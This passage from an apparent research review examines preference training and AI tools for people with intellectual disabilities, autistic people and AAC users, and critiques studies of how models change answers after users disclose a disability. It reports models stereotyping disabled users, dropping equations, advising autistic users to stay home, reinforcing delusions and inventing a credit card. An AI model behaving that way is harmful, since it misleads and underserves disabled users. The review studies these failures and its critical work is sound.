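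It would be risky to conclude much about individuals. With 40 to 45 repeated pairs, a person answering at random could easily have a kappa anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. One of the four "most consistent" participants had a kappa of only 0.065, and luck may have decided who was in that group. Asking in this way, with these pairs, yielded almost nothing that a shared model could learn from, but people with intellectual disabilities may still have stable views about what they read.

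### Raters without a disability contradict themselves too

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded choices express no real preference, and they sort ratings into four kinds. Non-attitudes are answers people give only because somebody asked. Constructed preferences are ones people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Artefacts arise when, for example, a rater misreads the task. Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and under different wordings.

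Their examples come from general datasets. One rater scored a chatbot's one-line reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and zero to a reworded version. When the same person had scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in another. The traits the researchers examined, including demographic and psychological ones, did little to explain which raters were inconsistent. So inconsistent scoring isn't limited to people with intellectual disabilities, although the experts' results suggest that Gao and colleagues' participants were more inconsistent.

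When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped, which suggests that the inconsistency is not just random noise. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers don't claim that the filtered verdicts are correct, and they leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Filtering raters by consistency poses a particular problem for disabled people. Any threshold strict enough to remove near-random choices would have excluded most of Gao and colleagues' participants. The model would then have learned from the experts, whose choices predicted the participants' choices no better than chance. Gao and colleagues tried a milder filter, training only on the four most self-consistent participants. Accuracy rose from 51% to 61% for one model and from 44% to 58% for another, but fell from 52%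 to 51% for the third. They tested the models on new choices by the same four people, so the gains are not evidence that the models would suit the other participants.

A developer could also treat inconsistent answers as a sign that the question was badly asked, and ask it differently. For *EASIER corpus*, a collection of difficult words with simpler synonyms, people with intellectual disabilities gave their opinions in group sessions. A moderator projected each sentence, read it aloud, and asked whether people knew the difficult word and what it meant before they discussed the alternatives. This method removes much of the reading and checks that people understand the word. But it is slow, at 25 words in three hours, and people in a group may agree with whoever speaks first.

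Another response to inconsistent choices is to have an AI judge make them instead of people. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification (2025)* uses an AI judge to produce preference data for simplification, and reports better results on single sentences than supervised fine-tuning on simplifications written by crowdworkers. An AI judge can produce as many consistent choices as a developer wants, but those choices don't show whether the texts it prefers are simple for readers with cognitive disabilities.

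### Measuring understanding

Säuberli and colleagues tested directly whether simplifying texts helps readers. They gave 12 German texts on a tablet to 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without, mostly current or former students. Each text had an original, a professionally simplified and an automatically simplified version. Participants read one version of each text, rated its difficulty on a five-point scale, and answered four multiple-choice questions with the text still on the screen. The app also recorded reading speed and the time taken to answer.

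People with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for the students. Guessing would have given about 25%. On half of the questions, no student gave a wrong answer. A text can therefore pass every check by typical raters even when its intended readers miss half of its content.

Säuberli and colleagues judged each measure by how well it distinguished the professionally simplified texts from the originals. For people with intellectual disabilities, comprehension questions did this best and difficulty ratings did it worst, though the students' ratings separated the versions clearly. This method assumes that the professional versions were easier for the readers with disabilities, which is likely but not certain. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, a systematic review of health leaflets in simplified language,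 found 14 studies with evidence of benefit, but most of the evidence was qualitative and only four studies used experimental designs.

Readers with intellectual disabilities rated the automatic simplifications slightly easier than the originals, but their comprehension improved only modestly. The students rated the simplifications no easier than the originals and did slightly worse on the comprehension questions. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the automatic texts looked like the simplified German that readers with disabilities were used to, and that errors in the texts bothered the students more. A model trained on the ratings from readers with disabilities might learn to make texts look easy without making them much easier to understand.

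Even the comprehension scores overstate how well the automatic versions worked. The model had deleted the information needed to answer 9 of the 48 questions, and the researchers excluded those questions from its results. A reader who needed one of those facts would have been better off with the original, however easy the simplification felt. Today's chatbots are newer and stronger than the model tested and probably lose less information. But shortening a long text still removes some, and researchers can only tell whether the loss matters by asking readers about what was removed.

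Reading speed was a poor measure of understanding, but it helped show when people had skipped the text. Some participants with intellectual disabilities had apparent reading speeds of thousands of words a minute, too fast to have read it. They skipped the originals more than either kind of simplification, so the automatic versions may have helped by keeping people reading, even when they added little to comprehension. The skipping is also another reason to distrust ratings, because people can rate a text they haven't read.

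Gao and colleagues suggest replacing DPO with KTO, which learns from "good" or "bad" labels on single texts, so nobody has to compare two. That would halve the reading for each judgement and remove the left–right problem. But ratings of single texts were the least reliable measure in Säuberli and colleagues' study. A yes-or-no label may be easier to give than a score out of five, though nobody has yet tested it with this group. An alternative is to ask the reader a question about the text and label the text "good" if they answer correctly. The label would then record a benefit to the reader, who wouldn't need to have an opinion about the text. However, someone would have to write a fair question for every text, and a model could learn to produce texts that help readers answer the questions at the expense of everything else in the text.

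### When the preference is clear but the benefit is disputed

Autism is not an intellectual disability, though some people have both. *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 11 autistic workers, nine of whom had a university degree. Unlike Gao and colleagues' participants, these workers had definite preferences and could explain them, so the study mainly tests whether people prefer what helps them.

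Each participant brought their own questions about communication at work, such as how to make contacts at a conference, and discussed them with what appeared to be two chatbots. One was GPT-4, and the other was a graduate student typing the replies. Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4. On seven-point scales, the participants rated it 5.8 for helpfulness and 6.1 for how well it understood them, compared with 4.2 and 4.8 for the student. GPT-4's replies were at first longer and a little faster, but when the researchers matched length and speed for the last five participants, the gap in helpfulness grew.

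Participants liked much about the chatbot's style. Nine mentioned the formatting, especially numbered or bulleted lists, and seven mentioned the speed. Some liked the polite tone, which one woman called "awfully earnest". *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI (2025)* cites earlier studies in which autistic people preferred less human-like chatbots, so people with cognitive disabilities may differ in the tone they prefer. Participants also valued being able to ask questions in private without anyone judging them.

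When information was missing, the student often asked follow-up questions, while GPT-4 guessed at the circumstances and answered at once. Seven participants found the questions off-putting, though four worried about GPT-4's assumptions. A model trained on these participants' choices would probably learn to ask fewer questions and assume more. That might make its advice worse in a way nobody could detect from the choices.

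Afterwards a counsellor and job coach who runs a training programme for autistic students reviewed the conversations. She thought much of GPT-4's advice matched her own, and called a suggestion to keep written records of a conflict "great, actually, perfect". But she also found advice that was vague, too optimistic or favoured the employer. One person was told to be approachable, with no explanation of how. People got help planning a request to a supervisor but not with what to do if the supervisor refused. A veterinary assistant facing a confrontation was told to put the patient's well-being and satisfaction first, which the counsellor thought could push the assistant into overwork. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues* (2024) reports that one participant who asked how to make friends got the suggestion to walk up to people and start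 talking.

The counsellor approved the student's replies without reservations, which made them her favourite, but they were the users' second choice. However, she was only one practitioner, and she appears to have advised the student beforehand on how to support autistic colleagues, so she may have been approving her own methods.

### Whether to trust the users or the practitioner

The users know their own workplaces and what they have already tried. Five of the 11 said they had nobody to turn to about communication at work, and some had found their families' reactions hurtful. For them, the alternative to GPT-4 was often no advice at all. Privacy and patience are also benefits in themselves, and the users are the best judges of whether they are getting them.

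Practitioners and autistic people may also want advice to serve different goals. Jang and colleagues point out that practitioners tend to help autistic people fit into existing workplaces, while their participants wanted to understand the unwritten rules without having to change who they are. *NeuroBridge (2025)*, a project that uses language models to help non-autistic people understand autistic ways of communicating, criticizes most earlier tools for encouraging autistic people to adapt to the dominant norms. A reward model trained on practitioners' ratings could lead an AI model to favor fitting in with every answer it gives.

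That argument only partly fits the counsellor's comments. She criticized GPT-4 on the users' behalf for assuming that everyone is comfortable with eye contact and casual conversation. She also worried about its advice to "embrace" one's unique qualities, because she had seen people get into trouble at work for doing so. She was concerned more about what would happen to autistic people who followed the advice than about what they should want.

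She was better placed than the participants to judge whether the advice would work, because she had watched clients act on similar advice. Participants rated it within minutes, before they could try it, and a clear numbered list can make a poor plan look sound. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by people who identified as autistic. They used ChatGPT to manage their emotions, organize tasks and interpret what non-autistic people meant. The researchers also found risks, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusional thinking, and a person whose delusions are reinforced may like the answer that harms them.

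Neither side has evidence about outcomes. Nobody followed the 11 participants back to work to see whether a conversation with a supervisor went better, and the counsellor was also predicting. Until someone collects that evidence, it seems reasonable to trust users about what they want to achieve and whether an answer is clear and bearable to read, and to give practitioners more weight on what is likely to happen next. Users also need the practitioner's warning in a form they can judge for themselves. GPT-4 could have kept its lists and earnest tone while adding what to do if the supervisor says no.

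Preference training does not separate a response's clarity from its likely results, because pairwise choices don't record the rater's reasons. Separate ratings for the two would help, provided that different people could supply them. The rating for results would still be a prediction until someone checked it against what happened.

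## Whose words a model produces for people who communicate through a device

People who use an AAC device often choose a language model's words under time pressure, because writing one sentence unaided can take a minute or more. They may accept a sentence they would never have written because it is already on the screen. So their choice may not reflect their preference, even if they read easily and know exactly what they want to say.

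### Why writing is slow

*It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that people speak at more than 150 words a minute, while text on an AAC device can come as slowly as two. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) reports an average closer to five. Researchers usually count five characters as a word, so at two words a minute, each letter or space takes six seconds.

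Eye-gaze systems use a camera to track where the user is looking, and the user presses a key by looking at it for a set time, perhaps a second. Someone with only one reliable movement, such as a blink or a puff of air, can use that movement as a switch. In Nomon, a system for switch users, every letter has its own rotating clock, and the user activates the switch when the right clock reaches noon. The system may need several clicks to identify the clock the user meant. In Dasher, users steer through nested boxes of letters with eye gaze or a mouse. People who don't read can choose symbols or parts of a photograph, but only from the vocabulary that somebody has added to the system.

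Language models can predict the next letter or word, expand an abbreviation, or propose a whole reply. Longer predictions save more effort but leave more of the wording to the model.

### Predicting the next letter

Dasher makes a letter larger, and so easier to hit, when it is more likely to come next, so better predictions make writing faster. Gaines and Vertanen tested models that had pretraining but no preference training, then trained one further on everyday conversations. They estimated the benefit by simulating a user who makes no mistakes and takes one second per key. An average conversational sentence took about 40 seconds without word predictions, 16.0 seconds with an older statistical model and 13.1 seconds with the adapted language model.

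Text from real AAC users is hard to obtain, partly for privacy reasons, so the researchers tested mainly on text invented by crowdworkers, who wrote messages and remarks about subjects such as meals and the weather. One test set came from an AAC user with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The table gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

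| Test text | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' written messages | 2.40 | 2.10 |
| Crowdworkers' conversational remarks | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| The AAC user's talks | 2.24 | 2.28 |

Adaptation improved results on text that crowdworkers imagined people saying, but slightly worsened them on text the AAC user had written. Gaines and Vertanen point out that the AAC user's texts were prepared talks about the user's life, with sentences more than twice as long as the crowdworkers'. The same person's small talk might have given a different result. Even so, developers who had tested only on the crowdworkers' text would have missed the decline.

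### What it costs to correct a near miss

*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) presents SpeakFaster, a system in which users type only the first letter of each word. For "I saw him play in the bedroom" they type "ishpitb", and the system offers up to five sentences that fit the letters and the conversation. In one of the researchers' examples, it offers "I saw him play in the backyard" instead. The user can open that sentence, select the wrong word and look for "bedroom" in a list of replacements. The counts below include the final selection that speaks the sentence aloud.

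| What the user does | Keystrokes and selections |
|---|---|
| Types the whole sentence without predictions | 30 |
| Types the initials and finds the right sentence | 8 |
| Types the initials and accepts "backyard" | 8 |
| Types the initials and picks "bedroom" from the replacements | 11 |
| Types the initials and has to spell out "bedroom" | At least 17 |

One man with ALS averaged between 3.5 and 5 seconds per gaze keystroke, so the three extra selections needed for the correction would take him another 10 to 15 seconds, or more than half a minute if he had to spell the word. In free conversation, the replacement list gave him the word he wanted in only 21% of attempts. Saying "backyard" and moving on is sensible if the exact room doesn't matter much, but it sends someone looking for a lost toy to the wrong place.

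SpeakFaster still helped this man, who wrote 61% faster in scripted dialogues, and a second man with ALS, who wrote 29% faster than his everyday speed. Nineteen people without disabilities, typing by hand on a phone, gained no speed overall and were about 10% slower in free conversation, because reading the proposals took more time than they saved in typing. A developer who tested only with people without disabilities might have abandoned a tool that worked for its intended users.

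### Why acceptance is weak evidence of preference

The Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use to turn choices into rewards, has no symbol for effort. A more realistic formula for an AAC user deciding whether to accept a proposal would be

P(accept) = σ( r(proposal) − r(own words) + e )

where r measures how much the user likes each wording and e is the value of the effort saved, on the same scale. Suppose a user would choose their own words 88% of the time if both options were equally easy. That corresponds to a reward gap of 2 in favour of their own words. If the saved effort is worth 3, they will accept the proposal 73% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) A reward model that ignores effort would conclude from these acceptances that the proposal is better by 1.

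The error is largest for the people who write most slowly, since they save the most time by accepting a prediction. It may also vary over a day, because Frisch and colleagues expect that users may accept longer predictions more often as they tire. A developer could misread that as a growing preference for long sentences.

Some choices are more informative than others. Picking any of five proposed sentences takes about the same effort, so the user's choice is fair evidence that the sentence was the best of the five, though not that it was what they meant. If the user reads the proposals and then types out a sentence instead, that is strong evidence against all five, because typing takes more effort than picking one.

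Time pressure makes it more useful to accept a model's suggestions. A joke that arrives a minute late is no longer funny, and in *Why So Serious?* (2024), some AAC users who tried AI help with humorous comments were willing to give up some authorship for speed.

### One user's record of his own acceptances

The most detailed account comes from a researcher who has used AAC full-time for more than a decade. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recorded his side of face-to-face conversations for seven months, 19,764 messages in all. The team used most of them for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI chat model, and he then used the model's suggestions for three months.

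He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages. But he types about 31 words a minute on an ordinary phone keyboard, so he could easily ignore a suggestion he didn't like, which makes his acceptances better evidence of preference than a gaze typist's would be. Even so, he once accepted the words "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which he hadn't originally intended to say but found accurate and helpful. A log of acceptances doesn't show whether a user found a better way to put something or gave up on saying what they meant.

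Recording also changed what he said. He avoided swearing and dark jokes because he didn't want the model to learn them, and he once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. An automatic filter then removed another 269 messages as potentially offensive, so the training data made him seem more polite than his friends knew him to be.

At least he had written the training messages without help from the model. If the team retrained it on his later messages, the suggestions he accepted would count as his own writing, though they would make up only about 2% of the words if his messages stayed the same length. For a gaze typist who accepts most sentences whole, suggestions could make up most of the words, and the model would be learning its own style as if it were the user's.

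### Sounding like oneself

AAC users raised the question of style before current chatbots existed. In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try a prototype that extended short replies, answered questions about the user's life and phrased requests for help. Participants thought it could save time and effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. In *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*, a university article about the study, Borgula (2023) reports that some of the prototype's responses were too formal for the situation. Valencia explained that AAC users "really take pride in the authorship of their words".

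That was an early prototype, and models can now imitate a person much better. The model's suggestions for Weinberg included Argentine slang and sentences that mixed Spanish and English as he does. But they also mentioned his religious background when he was introducing himself at work or chatting about the weekend. People reading his screen sometimes mistook a suggestion for something he had said. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

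### When somebody else chooses the vocabulary

Many children who use AAC don't choose among proposals, because an adult sets up their device. *Helping or Homogenizing?* (Zastudil, Holyfield et al., 2025) is about one such device, a photograph with spots that speak a word when the child touches them. In the study, 16 student speech therapists prepared these displays for imaginary children, using ordinary software for half of them and GPT-4o's proposals for the other half.

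| Measure | Ordinary software | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per display | 77 seconds | 63.5 seconds |
| Spots created | 94 | 153 |
| Different spots | 51 (54.3%) | 56 (36.6%) |
| Spots for building relationships | 5.3% | 0.7% |

The students kept 61.8% of GPT-4o's proposals unchanged and felt more confident with its help. Zastudil and colleagues conclude that the students relied on it too much and that the displays became more alike.

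The evidence that GPT-4o made the displays more alike is weaker than it looks. The share of different spots fell, but their number rose slightly, and longer lists for the same four photographs are bound to repeat more words. The researchers also compared each display's meaning with the average, and reported cosine similarities of 0.39 with GPT-4o and 0.46 without. As similarities, those figures mean that GPT-4o made the displays less alike, and they support the conclusion only if they are actually distances.

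The loss of social vocabulary is a more specific concern, since a child can't greet a friend with a word that isn't on the display. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to focus mainly on objects and activities, which may explain the loss. They also left the child's name and interests out of the prompt, and about four-fifths of the spots that students added themselves were personal. The students who judged what to accept were standing in for children and were mostly unfamiliar with such displays, and no child tried the results.

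### Which systems used preference-trained models

| System | Model | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Letter prediction (Gaines and Vertanen) | OPT, GPT-2 and others, some trained further on conversations | No |
| SpeakFaster (Cai and colleagues) | Pretrained LaMDA, fine-tuned on abbreviations | None described |
| Phrase prototype (Valencia and colleagues) | An early large language model | Unclear |
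| Photograph displays (Zastudil and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Almost certainly |
| Personal suggestions (Weinberg and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned on the user's messages | Almost certainly, before the fine-tuning |

The "almost certainly" is based on OpenAI's usual practice with chat models. Neither study compared its model with a version that lacked preference training, so neither shows whether that training caused over-formal phrases or narrower vocabulary. Preference training certainly isn't needed to explain the "backyard" mistake, since a model that has only learned which words are likely will make it too. The case against preference training here is mainly a warning about what would happen if developers treated acceptances as preferences.

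### Measuring whether the words worked

Frisch and colleagues criticize developers for designing around a "hypothetical standard user" with fixed needs. AAC users differ from one another, and the same person needs different things at different times. Someone may want slang with friends, exact wording with a doctor, and longer predictions late in the day when their eyes are tired. A separate reward model for each person would still average over these situations unless it was given information about them.

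Speed alone is a poor measure because a device can produce the wrong sentence quickly. Frisch and colleagues suggest recording how often users correct a prediction and when they accept one as close enough. They also suggest having users review their logs to rate how accurate the AI-assisted sentences were and how much control they kept. An AI judge could compare the meaning of a proposed sentence with what the user intended, although it might rate two sentences as close when one says "bedroom" and the other "backyard" because the rest of the words match.

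Frisch and colleagues' most direct measure is whether the conversation achieved its purpose, such as getting a request across. A listener who goes to the bedroom in response has understood the request, however it was worded. But a stiff, formal request can get a user a drink of water and still embarrass them in front of friends, so this measure can't replace the user's own judgement. The researchers also propose interviewing the user's conversation partners, who may notice that the timing or tone feels unnatural.

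The researchers have not yet tested their proposed AI features with AAC users, and their measures would need testing too. A later review has one clear advantage over live acceptances, because marking a sentence "what I meant" takes no more effort than marking it "close enough", so users no longer have to favour the model's wording to save effort. The review still takes time and energy from people who have little to spare, and they may censor themselves if logs are kept. Developers could ask about a small sample of sentences and let users delete any conversation before anyone else sees it.

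## What changes when the user mentions a disability

The fifth premise is that stating a need to the model does not fix the problem. Opponents propose that the user state the need once and the model remember it, so that the developer needs no disabled raters or special training data. Many of the failures described so far arose because the model had no information about the user. The mathematics of pooling gives the proposal some support, because a stated need supplies the hidden context that a reward model otherwise lacks.

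Some disabled users already rely on this remedy. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled Americans about what they tell chatbots. Seven welcomed the memory features that carry information from one conversation to the next. One had mentioned using a wheelchair, and ChatGPT later suggested accessible outings without a reminder. A blind participant said they needed to explain their blindness much less as models improved.

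When asked what they had disclosed, half of the participants first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant tells chatbots little beyond asking them to leave out asterisks and other stray punctuation. The opposing view is most plausible in cases like this, because a model can leave out asterisks without understanding blindness. When a user gives a diagnosis instead, the model has to work out what they need. A participant with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, named the condition and expected the model to infer that they couldn't stand, but it warned them not to stand up too quickly.

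### Accommodation and stereotyping

Accommodation means changing the answer in a way the person's need calls for. Changes that the need doesn't justify are stereotyping, and they usually happen because the model treats the person as a typical member of a group. The examples below illustrate this difference and are not results.

| Disclosure and question | Accommodation | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|
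| Uses a screen reader; how to derive a formula | Equations in a form the software can read aloud | An analogy instead of the equations |
| Uses a wheelchair; ideas for a date | Venues without steps | Only quiet evenings at home |
| Is autistic; whether to join colleagues for drinks | What to expect, and how to leave early | Advice to stay at home because autistic people dislike parties |

The first row resembles a real case. Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, asked a model to derive the Black–Scholes equation, a standard result about the price of options, and it gave a full derivation. When the same request followed a question about setting up the JAWS screen reader, the model compared options to insurance, left out every equation and offered to explain the mathematics later. Screen readers can read equations aloud if the page presents them properly, so blindness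 doesn't explain the omission.

A model can also fail by not changing its answer, as when ChatGPT told the blind Excel user to click the green button. Measuring how much an answer changes therefore isn't enough to judge whether it serves the user. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* proposes separating surface changes from structural ones, but this 2026 study had no human participants, so it can't show whether either kind helps anyone.

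### Whether naming a disability makes answers worse

The AccessEval benchmark tests this on a large scale. Panda and colleagues started with 234 neutral questions in six fields, including finance and education, and made nine versions of each, one for every type of disability they considered. That gave 2,106 pairs. "What should I know before going on a cruise?" became a question from a traveller with mobility impairments, for example. The researchers put all the questions to 21 models and scored the answers in three ways. VADER measures tone from lists of positive and negative words, Regard estimates how favourably a text presents people, and an AI judge rates relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. For each measure they calculated

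Δ = (1/N) × Σ 1( M_neutral − M_disability ≥ 0.05 × M_neutral )

where M is an answer's score, N is the number of pairs, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Δ is therefore the share of pairs in which the disability version scored at least 5% lower.

| Model | Lower on Regard | Lower on VADER | Lower on the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4% | 59.3% | 29.2% |
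| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 51.4% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.7% | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (lowest on the judge) | 55.0% | 55.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (highest on the judge) | 52.1% | 58.0% | 56.8% |

The formula behind these shares counts declines and ignores improvements, so noise alone could produce large shares. Suppose both versions get equally good answers, averaging 8 out of 10, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 (an invented figure). About 36% of pairs would then show a decline of at least 5%, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share, and another 36% would show an improvement of at least 5%.

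Noise isn't the whole explanation, because the judge's average score was lower for the disability versions in all 21 models. The significance tests treat the pairs as independent, although nine of them share each neutral question, so they overstate the certainty. For most models the difference was clear enough to survive that. Large declines were less common. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B, 12% of answers lost at least 20% of their score. (The same check put the share losing at least 5% at 58%, whereas the main results give 45% for that model.)

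A lower score may also mean that the question was harder. Advising a cruise passenger with a mobility impairment requires knowledge of ships' cabins, gangways and ports that general cruise advice does not. In other questions, mentioning the disability barely changes the answer. A person with a speech impairment needs much the same emergency fund as anyone else, so it is unclear what a judge should reward. Still other questions are about disabled people rather than from them, such as how parents can support children with vision impairments.

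The tone scores are even harder to interpret. A tool that counts negative words may penalize an answer just for containing "impairment" or "disorder". It can also score a biased answer too favorably, since *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) notes that texts full of positive words can conceal bias.

Δ compares each model with itself, so it doesn't rank models by how well they serve disabled people. A weak model that answers both versions badly can look better than a strong one. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, did better than GPT-4o on this measure, but a disabled user might still get a more useful answer from GPT-4o. All 21 models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

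The most persuasive evidence in AccessEval is individual mistakes, which are wrong regardless of how the model answered the neutral query. One model recommended a nonexistent credit card for people with mental health conditions. Another suggested a screen reader for someone with a hearing impairment.

*DisaBench* (2026) comes closer to real disclosure because it includes ordinary first-person questions. Annotators labelled 13.9% of the answers to these questions harmful, although the questions weren't meant to provoke harm. The rate was 30.3% for advice on money and social circumstances. Automatic detectors flagged only 1% or 2% of the harmful answers. These figures can't show how often disclosure caused the harm, though, because there were no matching questions that omitted the disability.

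### Which disabilities models overlook

A model needs some information about a disability to accommodate it. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible, and checked which of nine types of disability the answers covered. Average coverage ranged from 44% to 64% of the types, depending on the model. GPT-4.1, which had the broadest coverage, mentioned vision in 91% of its answers and mobility in 89%, but genetic and developmental disorders in 40% and speech in 26%. It gave several concrete details about vision in 34% of answers, about speech in 3%, and about genetic and developmental disorders in none.

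These omissions don't prove that the models lack the information. Dash and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, which leaves little room to cover nine types of disability. A model that doesn't mention speech impairments when asked about offices may still have plenty of useful information for a user who says they have one, but none of the questions came from such a user.

*AccessEval* provides some support for the pattern, since the judge marked down 48% of answers about speech and 37% of those about vision. In *DisaBench*, by contrast, harmful answers were most common for vision (37.3%) and less common for hearing and speech (30.0%) when its deliberately provocative questions are included. The two results may be compatible, because a model can have plenty of information about screen readers and still stereotype blind people.

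### How disclosure changes advice

Autism makes it harder to tell accommodation from stereotyping, because the same change in advice may suit one autistic person and not another. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two options in dilemmas built around 12 stereotypes of autistic people, such as that they are introverted or uninterested in romance. The models gave 345,000 answers to users who said they were autistic, users who didn't, and users who claimed a stereotypical trait or its opposite.

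When users disclosed that they were autistic, the models became about 2.4 times as likely, on average, to advise declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave that advice 74.4% of the time after disclosure and 15.5% of the time without it. Most models also became more likely to advise against going on a date, confronting somebody or trying something new. Disclosure made a significant difference in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. It had little effect on dilemmas about intelligence, honesty or meanness.

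The 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about this advice. One appreciated not being "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. A third expected condescension after seeing the percentages, but found the model's explanation more considerate than they had expected. Only one said they wouldn't disclose their autism when asking for advice. The researchers conclude that users can see the same advice as either bias or personalization.

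That may be true of a single answer, but it does little to justify a jump from 15.5% to 74.4%. The user's other circumstances were the same in both conditions, and autism alone is a poor guide to whether a particular person would enjoy a particular evening. An accommodating answer might explain what the decision depends on, or suggest going for an hour. The experiment made the models pick one option, which ruled out such answers and may have exaggerated the shift. Some participants preferred the longer, unrestricted answers because they were specific and practical.

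Wohn and colleagues checked whether disclosing autism changed the advice in the same dilemmas as claiming a stereotypical trait did. Averaged over the stereotypes, the correlation was only between 0.01 and 0.33, depending on the model, so the models weren't simply replacing "autistic" with the trait. A general caution towards autistic users would fit these results better. Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) found a related assumption in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, where GPT-4o-mini played all four members of a group that included one autistic person. It portrayed the autistic member as struggling to fit in and the others as responsible for accommodating that person.

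### When the answer should change but doesn't

In *Common Sense or Ableism?* (2026), Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues tested whether models can work out what a disability implies. They took 900 questions from three common-sense tests and told three models that the person in each question was autistic, had a vision impairment or had long COVID. They then checked whether the models changed their answers when disabled annotators thought the official answer no longer fitted. For example, one question is what a light breakfast before work would avoid, and the official answer is "a full stomach". For someone with long COVID, which often affects digestion, "indigestion" may be a better answer.

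They measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share changed when it should change + share kept when it should stay)

Random guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from 34% to 70%, and GPT-5, the newest of the three models, scored between 34% and 55%.

The 34% figure is much less reliable than it looks. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both got it on questions about physical tasks, where disabled annotators had flagged only 8 of 300 items as unsuitable for an autistic person. Those eight items account for half the score, so a model would get 34% if it missed all eight and kept 68% of the other answers. It is also unclear whether the eight were the right ones, since the two autistic annotators never flagged the same item. The researchers counted any departure from the official answer as an adaptation, even if the model had just got the question wrong. They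 also capped the GPT models' output at 100 tokens, which may have hampered GPT-5 because it normally reasons at length before it answers.

The autistic annotators agreed most on questions about everyday situations, with a kappa of 0.29. Even on these questions, the models scored between 45% and 61%, little better than chance. The study gives some reason to doubt that models reliably infer needs from a diagnosis, but little evidence about how they handle a plainly stated need.

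### Expert questions and newer models

The Black–Scholes example comes from the most recent test, in which Upadhyay and colleagues put 500 academic questions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They asked each question alone and with 26 different disclosures, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility", none of which they intended as a request for simpler content. An index of lost technical content, from 0 to 1, averaged 0.34. The average was highest in physics (0.53) and lowest in medicine (0.21).

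Like AccessEval's formula, this index counts losses but not gains. An answer to a user who disclosed a disability lost points for missing notation, specialist terms or sentences similar to those in the original answer, even if it added better ones. Upadhyay and colleagues stress that the average is reliably above zero, but the index can't be negative, so any difference it detects makes it positive. They generated only one answer per condition. Asking each question twice without a disclosure would have shown how much of the 0.34 is ordinary variation. The index was almost the same after disclosures of cognitive disabilities as after sensory or physical ones. That could mean models wrongly simplify for everyone who discloses a disability, or that most of the measured loss has nothing to do with disability.

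Reading level is a fairer measure because it can rise as well as fall. It fell by an average of 0.86 of a US school grade when users mentioned a disability, making the answers slightly plainer. But 16 of the 26 disclosures came in an earlier message about something like screen-reader settings, while the comparison conversations had no earlier message. An earlier message unrelated to disability, such as a question about printer settings, might also have made the next answer plainer.

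Human judgements suggest that at least some of the losses were real. One hundred people with relevant backgrounds compared 300 pairs of answers, and in 82.4% of cases they judged that the answer given without disclosure offered better access to the knowledge. The researchers also saw the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, all from late 2025, but tested them only on prompts that had already caused large losses in the open-weight models. The results therefore show that the problem can occur in commercial models, but they don't measure how often. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may handle disclosure better.

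### What disclosure costs

Disclosure would carry a privacy risk even if it worked perfectly. Three of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed thought mainly about the company that stores their words, and they told chatbots less than they would tell a person they trusted. Another had written their disability into a chatbot's settings. When the company behind one of their chatbots quickly turned them down for an internship, they wondered whether it had looked at their history. They had no evidence that it had and no way to check.

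Users don't always decide what a model remembers. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people. The system had created 96% of them without a request, and it had stored health information about 35% of the people. Users who avoid the memory feature to protect their privacy have to repeat themselves. One blind participant gives the same formatting instructions in every new conversation rather than have them saved.

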